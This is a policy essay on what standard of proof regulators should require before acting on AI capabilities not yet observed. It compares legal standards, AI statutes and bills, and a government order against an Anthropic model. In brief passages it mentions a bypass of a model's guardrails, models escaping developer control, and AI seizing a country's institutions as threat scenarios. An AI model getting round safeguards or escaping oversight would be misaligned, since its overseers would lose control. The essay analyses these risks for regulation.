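# What standard of proof should regulators require for AI capabilities not yet observed?

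## What is a standard of proof, and what is an unobserved capability?

A standard of proof is a rule about how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. An American jury has to be nearly certain of guilt before it convicts someone, while a judge in a contract dispute only has to think a breach more likely than not. The criminal standard is higher because a wrongful conviction can send an innocent person to prison, whereas a mistake in a contract dispute makes the wrong party lose money.

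Some of the AI dangers that most worry researchers come from abilities that no current model has shown, such as guiding a team through the invention of a new biological weapon. The evidence for these dangers is expert opinion, extrapolation from existing models and analogy with earlier technologies. Regulators may act too late if they wait for stronger evidence, or needlessly cripple a useful product if they act on a guess. Lawyers have a well-developed vocabulary for how much evidence is enough, but they built most of it for events that have already happened.

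### The ladder of standards

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) ranks American standards of proof roughly from least to most demanding. A hunch does not meet even the lowest. The Supreme Court rejected an airport stop based on an officer's sense that two people with similar bags were hiding that they were together, even though the stop turned up cocaine. To stop or frisk someone, the police need reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts they can put into words. To arrest someone, they need probable cause, a "fair probability" of crime. The law thus already allows some serious actions on less than even odds. When an officer found cocaine in a car with three people in it, the Court let the police arrest all three, though no evidence pointed to any one of them.

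| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Typical use | Judges' average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing | Brief stop, pat-down | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of wrongdoing | Arrest, search warrant | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Belief that the fact is more likely true than not | Most civil cases | 54.4% | 5.4 |
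| Clear and convincing evidence | Belief that the fact is highly probable | Civil commitment to a psychiatric hospital, ending parental rights | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Firm conviction of guilt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The percentages come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), which surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It used a convenience sample, but its figure for reasonable doubt is close to the 8.9 out of 10 that Rita Simon and Linda Mahan got from judges around 1970.

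The lower standards are much less clearly defined. Probable cause is supposed to be clearly weaker than preponderance, but the judges set the two less than five percentage points apart. They varied so widely on reasonable suspicion that one judge might require 20% and another 65%. Jurors may see little difference between standards at all. The 69 jurors in the older research put preponderance at 7.3 out of 10 and reasonable doubt at 7.9.

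Many lawyers dislike putting numbers on standards of proof. In a District of Columbia robbery case, the only witness rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and the appeals court overturned the guilty finding, partly because the judges surveyed by Simon and Mahan had wanted more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called quantifying reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He may be right about juries, but forecasts about AI often come as percentages, and somebody has to decide whether 30% is enough to act on. The survey averages can serve as rough markers for that decision, as long as it doesn't depend on the difference between 50% and 54%.

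### Two burdens

"Burden of proof" can mean either of two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever has it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose an agency wants to stop a company from releasing a model. If the agency has the burden of production, it must present evidence that the model is dangerous, such as a test in which the model completed most of a cyberattack. The company then answers with tests of its own. If the two sets of results look equally good, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. That may be the agency, or it may be the company if the legislature put the burden there. Who bears this burden matters more for AI than for most products, because it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability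 than that it lacks one.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, places the burden of proof in formal hearings on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. An agency that wants to stop a release would therefore normally have to prove that it should be stopped.

### What an agency must find, and what a court checks

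Agencies usually decide first, and courts review the decision afterwards. People often mistake the tests courts use in that review for standards of proof, because their names sound similar.

The main standard is substantial evidence, which the Supreme Court gave its usual definition in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938). The National Labor Relations Board had found that a group of New York utilities coerced workers over their choice of union. The companies complained that the appeals court had upheld the findings merely because the record was not "wholly barren of evidence". The Court agreed that the Board needed more than a scrap of evidence. It required "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", and said uncorroborated rumour was not enough. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Court repeated that the evidence must do more than create a suspicion.

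A court applying the substantial evidence test does not reweigh the evidence. Suppose an agency thinks a fact is 55% likely, and judges reading the same record would have said 40%. The judges should still uphold the agency's finding if a reasonable person could have reached it. The test therefore limits how far courts can second-guess an agency, and it does not correspond to a fixed percentage in the table.

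"Substantial evidence" can also set a standard of proof, as the Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with investment advisers, after finding fraud and other violations by a preponderance of the evidence. He argued that so severe a penalty required clear and convincing evidence. Seven justices disagreed, holding that the phrase "substantial evidence" has different meanings in two sections of the Administrative Procedure Act. In the section on hearings, it requires the agency to weigh both sides and decide by a preponderance, while in the section on judicial review it means the reasonableness check from *Consolidated Edison*.

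Two justices dissented, arguing that courts had long required clear and convincing evidence of fraud and that nothing suggested Congress wanted less from the Commission. The majority answered that the choice belonged to Congress, within constitutional limits. Preponderance is therefore the default for formal agency hearings, and a legislature that wanted more certainty before an agency blocked an AI model could write a higher standard into the statute.

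Arbitrary-and-capricious review is also a test for courts to apply. Judges check that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. However sure an agency is of its facts, it can still lose because it ignored an obvious alternative.

Which of these tests applies depends on the kind of proceeding. *Steadman* covers decisions that an agency makes on a formal record, typically about one party, with witnesses and cross-examination. An order forbidding one company to release one model could take that form. To require every developer of large models to run certain tests, an agency would normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain its final text. The Act sets no general standard of proof for that process, and courts usually ask only whether the result is arbitrary. Regulators therefore don't have to prove danger by a preponderance before writing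 a rule, unless the statute behind the rule requires it.

Regulators also don't have to wait for the harm to occur. In *Consolidated Edison*, the feared harm was a strike that would cut off New York's power, halting trains and telegraph service. No such strike had happened, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could authorise measures to prevent one. The Court nevertheless struck down the part of the Board's order that cancelled the utilities' contracts with another union, partly because the Board's account of how that union had gained its members rested on "mere conjecture".

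### How sure, and of how large a risk?

A risk threshold is the size of risk, in probability and severity, that a law treats as justifying action. It is separate from the standard of proof, which is how sure the regulator must be that the risk is that large. A regulator could therefore coherently find that "more likely than not, there is a 1% chance of catastrophe." The 1% chance of catastrophe is the risk, and "more likely than not" is how sure the regulator is of it. Similarly, an engineer could be almost certain that a bridge has a 1% chance of failing in the next flood.

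The rule can be written in a line. Let R be the true size of the risk, t the risk threshold and s the standard of proof. The regulator acts if

P(R ≥ t | evidence) > s.

If t is 1% and s is 50%, a regulator who is 60% confident that the chance of catastrophe is at least 1% may act, even if they think catastrophe almost certainly won't happen.

Much of the public argument about AI confuses the two. If the law's threshold is 1%, the sceptics' objection that nobody has shown that AI will probably cause a disaster is irrelevant. Worried people make the reverse mistake when they argue that high stakes make almost any evidence sufficient. High stakes are a good reason to set t low, but showing that they also justify lowering s requires a separate argument about the consequences of error.

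Keeping the two apart can allow a regulator to act on a lower overall chance of catastrophe but not on a higher one. One regulator might be 60% confident that the risk is 1% and 40% confident that it is zero, which gives an overall chance of 0.6%. A second might be only 10% confident that there is any risk, but think that if there is, it is 50%, which gives an overall chance of 5%. Under the rule above, only the first regulator may act, which seems wrong because the second's estimate is about eight times as high.

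One solution is to require proof of the overall chance of harm, so that 5% meets a 1% threshold. But the second regulator's number depends heavily on a 10% estimate that may have very little evidence behind it, and a court would struggle to review it. This problem matters for AI because the largest alleged risks often have the least evidence. A statute should at least specify which fact the regulator must find.

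AI companies' own policies already treat the standard of proof separately from the capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level. That is a very low standard of proof for a very high threshold. By September further testing had provided stronger proof, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the threshold, whose definition had not changed.

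### Three kinds of unobserved capability

An unobserved capability is a dangerous ability that no current model has been shown to have. Autonomous hacking of well-protected systems was a common example until Astra. Help with making known chemical and biological weapons no longer qualifies either, because in July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treated its Claude Opus 5 as able to provide it. The remaining capabilities fall into three groups, each with different evidence available.

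A model may already have abilities that no one has drawn out. Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation, and when they do it badly the model looks weaker than it is. The best current candidate for such a hidden ability is help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for this, CB-2, covers models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a June report on the model's testing, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, points out that the negative judgement depends mostly on models failing in exercises with human participants.

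Such failures can have causes other than the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to the product and its tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. That looks like a real weakness, so the ability is probably absent, though the tests don't support a much stronger conclusion. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic did not wait for certainty before introducing protective measures for novel weapons with Mythos 5, even though it judged the threshold uncrossed.

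Other abilities are absent today, but people expect them in the next model or one soon after. The clearest example is the ability to replace a leading laboratory's research staff, which might speed up the development of other capabilities. In July Anthropic judged Opus 5 "not close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Yet in November the testing organisation METR estimated, in a figure Mowshowitz cites, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its AI research threshold. So the acceleration has already been observed, though people dispute whether it is large enough to cross the threshold, and full replacement of the staff is still a forecast.

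Forecasts of this sort can come true quickly, leaving regulators little notice. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models could discover flaws and pieces of exploits but did not reach the Critical threshold. Astra then reached it. One such jump doesn't show that research ability will advance in the same way.

The last group consists of capabilities unlike anything anyone has seen. One example is the ability to take control of a country's institutions and keep it against organised human resistance. Models have shown some abilities that would help, such as autonomous hacking, but nobody has observed the full capability, and it is unclear how these abilities would combine. With no series of test scores to extend to the next model, a regulator would have to rely on theory, expert opinion and comparison with other technologies, and would find it hard to say even what a preponderance of such evidence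 looks like.

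## What proof do today's AI laws and bills ask for?

The American AI safety laws passed so far require almost no proof of danger from regulators, because they give regulators almost no power to stop a model. They make companies write down how they judge their own risks, and they punish companies that mislead the public or break their own rules. Bills that would let the government block a model require much more proof. The risk must be imminent, which is hard to show for a capability nobody has seen. The federal government has forced a leading model offline once, in June 2026, using export controls and giving no public explanation.

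Today's AI laws and bills rarely name a standard of proof. They use words such as "reasonable", "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", which mostly describe how large or how close a risk has to be. A court's default rules usually determine how sure someone has to be of that risk.

### California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about models that cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

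The bill became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. As introduced, it exempted developers from most of its requirements only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The final text instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and forbade them to release a model if such a risk existed.

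Reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence. To enforce it, California's Attorney General would have had to sue, and the state's Evidence Code makes preponderance of the evidence the default standard in civil cases. The Attorney General would have had to convince a judge that the developer had probably been careless, but not that a catastrophe was probable. This is possible even when no one has observed the capability, because a developer who never checked whether its model could help build a weapon might well be careless, whatever the check would have found.

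In its 2024 letter on SB-1047, which commenters quote in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and called the catastrophes "still hypothetical". Under that approach, nobody has to prove an unobserved capability, because courts step in only after harm occurs. The legislature partly adopted this approach by limiting the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

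Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He criticized the bill for singling out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He also agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

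Newsom found that an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" was missing. A trajectory is a projection, so he wasn't demanding to see the danger first, though people sometimes read his message that way. A regulator could satisfy him by measuring today's models and extending the trend to the next one. That would work much less well for a capability with no earlier measurements to extend. Newsom also didn't say how good the projection had to be, which a standard of proof would specify.

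### Companies as judges of their own risk

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

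"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably anticipate, and "material" excludes trivial ones, but neither word sets a probability threshold. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic may well be material. If a company disagrees, SB 53 does not let the state block the model on the ground that the company is wrong.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The false-statement rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. So a company that honestly and reasonably announces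 that its model can't help design a novel weapon doesn't break that rule if it turns out to be wrong.

When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that these requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. Companies that do less can also comply. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which satisfied the law with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI say more.

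SB 53 names standards of proof in its whistleblower protections. An employee who handles safety risks can report a danger if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. If the employee later sues for retaliation, they have to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to their punishment. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. California law is much vaguer about the proof a company needs to release a model.

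New York came closer to a ban. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. It requires faster incident reports than SB 53 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Those rules could make companies explain their evidence better, but the department can't use them to ban a model merely because it finds the explanation weak.

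Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent auditor to check large developers every year from 2028. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase works for company accounts because accountants spent decades agreeing on what it means. AI auditors have no comparable body of practice for deciding, for example, whether a failed laboratory exercise shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Illinois also gave no agency explicit power to fill in the details. The company being audited pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If he is right, the standard of proof in Illinois audits will drift towards what the companies prefer.

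### Europe's two triggers

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers over models and requires different evidence for investigating a danger than for acting on it. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the Commission can then demand documents or test the model.

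Article 93 sets a higher bar for mitigation. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk when the Commission's evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

"Reason to suspect" closely resembles the reasonable suspicion standard for American police. "Serious and substantiated concern" is less clear. "Substantiated" means that the Commission needs evidence it can point to. But a person can have a serious and well-supported concern about something they think probably won't happen, so the phrase doesn't obviously require a preponderance of the evidence. It is most naturally read as requiring more than suspicion but less than proof that something is more likely than not, though a court could reasonably read it more strictly.

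Article 93 gives the least guidance on its harshest measure. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", but the clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat the words about serious and substantiated concern that apply to mitigations such as a new filter. It would be strange if withdrawing a model took weaker evidence than ordering a filter. The Commission would still have to respect proportionality, the general principle of EU law that a measure must not go further than its aim requires.

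Both triggers concern existing models, so they don't suit abilities that people expect in a model that a company hasn't trained yet. They are better suited to abilities that a model may already have but nobody has yet drawn out, because the Commission can test for those.

The Act also puts the burden of persuasion on developers when the consequence is more supervision. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings it under the rules on systemic risk. A developer can avoid those rules by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the developer can't demonstrate this, the Commission has to reject the arguments.

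### The order against Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a preview version found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with guardrails to prevent misuse.

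Within days, the government learned of a way to bypass those guardrails. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

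The legal authority was export control. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, so an order of this kind can reach people inside the United States. Commerce can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, an individual notice that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, said such letters don't necessarily go through the same multi-agency review as licences.

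Several of the regulations behind these letters refer to an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a dangerous user or use, but they don't say how sure the department has to be. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on hearings and judicial review. The usual checks on a federal agency, substantial evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious review, therefore mostly don't apply. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but the grounds for one are much narrower.

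The order's known trigger was a bypass of Fable 5's guardrails, as Insurance Journal described in *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). People had already observed what Mythos-class models could do to software, and the new fact was that the protection around one of them could fail. Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This objection has some force, because if people can bypass the guardrails of every leading model, a bypass of Fable 5's is weak evidence that it is unusually dangerous. As Bullock says, whether the order was wise depends on how serious this particular bypass was.

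Outsiders can't settle it because the government didn't explain itself publicly, as the Cato Institute noted. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. It reported speculation about a quarrel with the administration, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. A written finding would have helped either side. If the bypass did open up a dangerous hacking tool, the government could have said so in general terms without publishing the method. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "grounded in technical facts".

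### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had been negotiating a federal AI bill for months when the Fable order came. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have set up a system of licensed auditors. Bullock thought it the best federal framework yet, but noted that a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

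The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use "upon a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination". Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Breaking an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

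Requiring a "written finding" makes the Secretary commit to a reason that a court can examine later, which the Fable 5 letter did not do publicly, but it doesn't specify whether the Secretary has to be 30% or 80% sure. A "preliminary determination" presumably requires less certainty than a final finding, but how much less is also unspecified. If the enacted law didn't require a formal hearing or set its own test, the preponderance rule in *Steadman* wouldn't apply, and judges would ask mainly whether the Secretary had been arbitrary.

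The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary more. A hidden ability could pose an imminent risk if it is in a model that people are already using or one about to go on sale. But suppose the Secretary has excellent evidence that next year's model will be able to run its own research programme, and that this will probably lead to worse things the year after. The risk still might not be imminent. In that case, changing the standard of proof wouldn't help the Secretary, because the law requires an imminent risk and there isn't one.

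### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential 37-page draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank, according to Luis Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). But it described the power to block AI models in enough detail to start a dispute.

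Anthropic's leaked draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The numbers match those in California's SB 53, but that law requires companies to assess and write about "foreseeable and material" risks, whereas the draft would use "foreseeable and imminent" risk as the test for whether the government could act.

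That one-word change matters a great deal. Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the chance of an engineered pandemic within five years, and such a pandemic would kill a million people. The model's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, 200 times the draft's threshold of 50. A judge could accept all these figures and still find that the harm was not imminent.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, as AI policy journalist Shakeel Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). It would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, the users and the public. If Commerce won, the initial suspension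 would last 45 days.

"Without deference" removes the leeway that the substantial evidence test gives an agency, so the judge's own estimate would decide the case. If the standard were preponderance of the evidence and the judge thought it only 40% likely that the model posed the required risk, the model would stay on sale, even if the department's experts disagreed.

Neither Hashim's account of the blocking power nor Anthropic's public defence of it specifies a standard of proof. When a statute doesn't set one, federal courts normally use preponderance of the evidence in civil cases. Commerce would then have to show that the model more likely than not posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of the required size. The standard of proof may therefore be fairly ordinary, even though the test itself is very demanding.

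| Power | Who decides | What they have to find | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk | An alert, which can lead to an investigation |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Mitigation measures |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Restriction or suspension for about 45 days |
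| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Restriction or suspension for up to 90 days, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, without deference | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Suspension for an initial 45 days |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | No finding made public | Loss of access for foreign nationals |

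### The fight over "a meaningful standard"

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Among other complaints, he pointed out that the draft told the court to consider the harm a blocking order would cause, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. Federal judges weigh the harm to both sides when deciding on an ordinary injunction.

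A judge who has just found an imminent risk to more than 50 people may still need reminding of it in a close case, where the danger is an uncertain forecast and the developer can state its losses to the nearest million dollars. Evidence about unobserved capabilities will produce many close cases. A defender could reply that the judge hardly needs the reminder, which is probably right in an obvious emergency.

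Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. It would create the new federal route, but it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Stanciuc adds that the draft would bar any other federal agency or official from suspending one.

Commerce would also have had trouble collecting its evidence. Outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves as qualified and be paid by the companies they graded. Bullock again predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator picked by the company would probably be the government's only source of information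 inside it. This dependence seems to be the draft's worst feature. Putting the burden of persuasion on the government is defensible when the government can get the facts, but here the developer would hold nearly all of them, and an evaluator it had chosen would decide what to pass on.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He compared the power to halt a model with the way urgent workplace and chemical dangers come before the courts today. He wrote that the power was substantial and open to abuse, so "it makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard". He agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds. He also conceded that the wording of the draft's override of state law needed work.

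Cimino didn't say whether "a meaningful standard" meant preponderance or clear and convincing evidence. Mowshowitz mainly objected to the order of events. He argued that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because frontier AI can involve mistakes that nobody can undo. He pointed out that this had already happened with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and said a formal power with a quick court challenge would be better.

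Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A provisional order that expires unless a court confirms it would let the government act on incomplete evidence while giving it a reason to gather the rest quickly. Anthropic's own *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, had listed a similar measure as one option for policymakers. It described provisional remedies for imminent catastrophic risks, "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". The framework would also have let an agency seek remedies when a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". That test is much easier to meet for an unobserved capability than a test of imminence.

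Anthropic had a reason to be wary. Hashim, who disliked the draft, called it the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. But the draft might not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. Cimino said it left export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. If so, an administration with a weak case could skip the court and send another letter. That seems to conflict with the reported bar on suspensions by any other agency, and a finished bill would have to make clear which is correct.

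### From blocking models to blocking training

Anthropic's position kept changing. By October 29, less than two weeks after the leak, it had told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. The leaked draft would have denied California that option. Newsom had already ordered a study of a "kill switch" for frontier models, due by November 16, Rijo notes. SB 53 doesn't let a court block a model for being too risky, so the state would need new legislation to allow it.

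Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training before a model is finished. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had asked California not to enforce safety rules before a catastrophe.

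The FRONTIER Act would reach this stage too, since the Secretary could suspend a model's development. Proof is much harder to get when a regulator wants to block training. A regulator can test a finished model before its release, or a partly trained version midway through training, but before training starts there is no model to test. The government would then have to argue from the size of the planned training run, the abilities of earlier models and the opinions of people who build them. A judge who insisted on evidence about the model itself would always rule for the company.

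## How sure should a regulator be, given the costs of error?

A regulator judging an unobserved capability can err by acting against a danger that isn't real (a false positive) or by failing to act against one that is (a false negative). A higher standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a calculation of expected harm often justifies acting on a chance of only a few percent, far below the "more likely than not" standard that courts apply by default when a statute is silent. The biggest weakness of this calculation is that nobody may be able to defend the probability it uses.

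### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a needless measure and L the loss from a missed danger. In the simplest case, the measure works perfectly, and its cost can be ignored if the danger is real.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts | 0 | C |
| Regulator does nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. The regulator should act when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

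p > C/(C + L).

If a needless block is as bad as a missed danger, C = L and the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. Requiring 75% certainty before the government blocks a model, roughly the clear and convincing evidence standard, in effect treats a needless block as three times as bad as a missed danger (C = 3L). That could be reasonable if the product is valuable and the danger is modest, but it is very hard to defend if the danger could kill a million people.

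The law professor John Kaplan published this reasoning in 1968, with juries in mind. In the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, his rule is to convict when P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Replacing Dg with L and Di with C gives the formula above. Kaplan thought the rule explained why criminal courts require more proof than civil ones.

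The law professor Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that mathematical methods conflict with other values that trials protect. For instance, a jury that followed such a method might convict someone it thought was probably innocent if the crime was dangerous enough. The objection is much weaker for a regulator, because an order to postpone a release doesn't declare anyone guilty.

The simple version does leave out two things. A delayed model costs its developer money whether or not it was dangerous, and the delay may prevent only part of the harm. So let the measure cost C either way, and let it avert a share e of the loss. Acting now costs C + p(1 − e)L, against pL for doing nothing, and the regulator should act when

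p > C/(eL).

For a measure that costs $2 billion and would avert half of a $200 billion loss, the threshold is 2/(0.5 × 200), or 2%.

The threshold depends heavily on e, the share of the loss that the measure averts. If the measure averts only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and if it averts less than 1%, even certainty about the danger wouldn't justify it. People who argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe often overlook how much a proposed measure would help. If a rival would release an equally capable model a month later, blocking the first one may achieve almost nothing.

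### From a chance of harm to proof of a capability

The p in these formulas is the overall chance of the loss. The two regulators in the earlier example faced overall chances of catastrophe of 0.6% and 5%, so if the break-even point is 2%, only the second should act.

Courts are more used to deciding facts, such as whether a model can guide a team through making a new pathogen. To adapt the formula to such questions, let h be the chance that the loss follows if the model has the capability, and assume there is no loss without the capability. The regulator should then act when the probability of the capability exceeds C/(ehL).

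With the same costs as before, if h is 10%, the regulator needs to be only 20% sure that the model has the capability. If h is 4%, the regulator needs to be 50% sure, which is the ordinary preponderance standard. If h is 1%, no proof of the capability is enough, because even a model that certainly had it would be too unlikely to cause the loss. So a regulator that takes catastrophe seriously can still be right to demand strong proof of a capability, if most models with that capability would never cause a catastrophe.

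### What a standard does to behaviour

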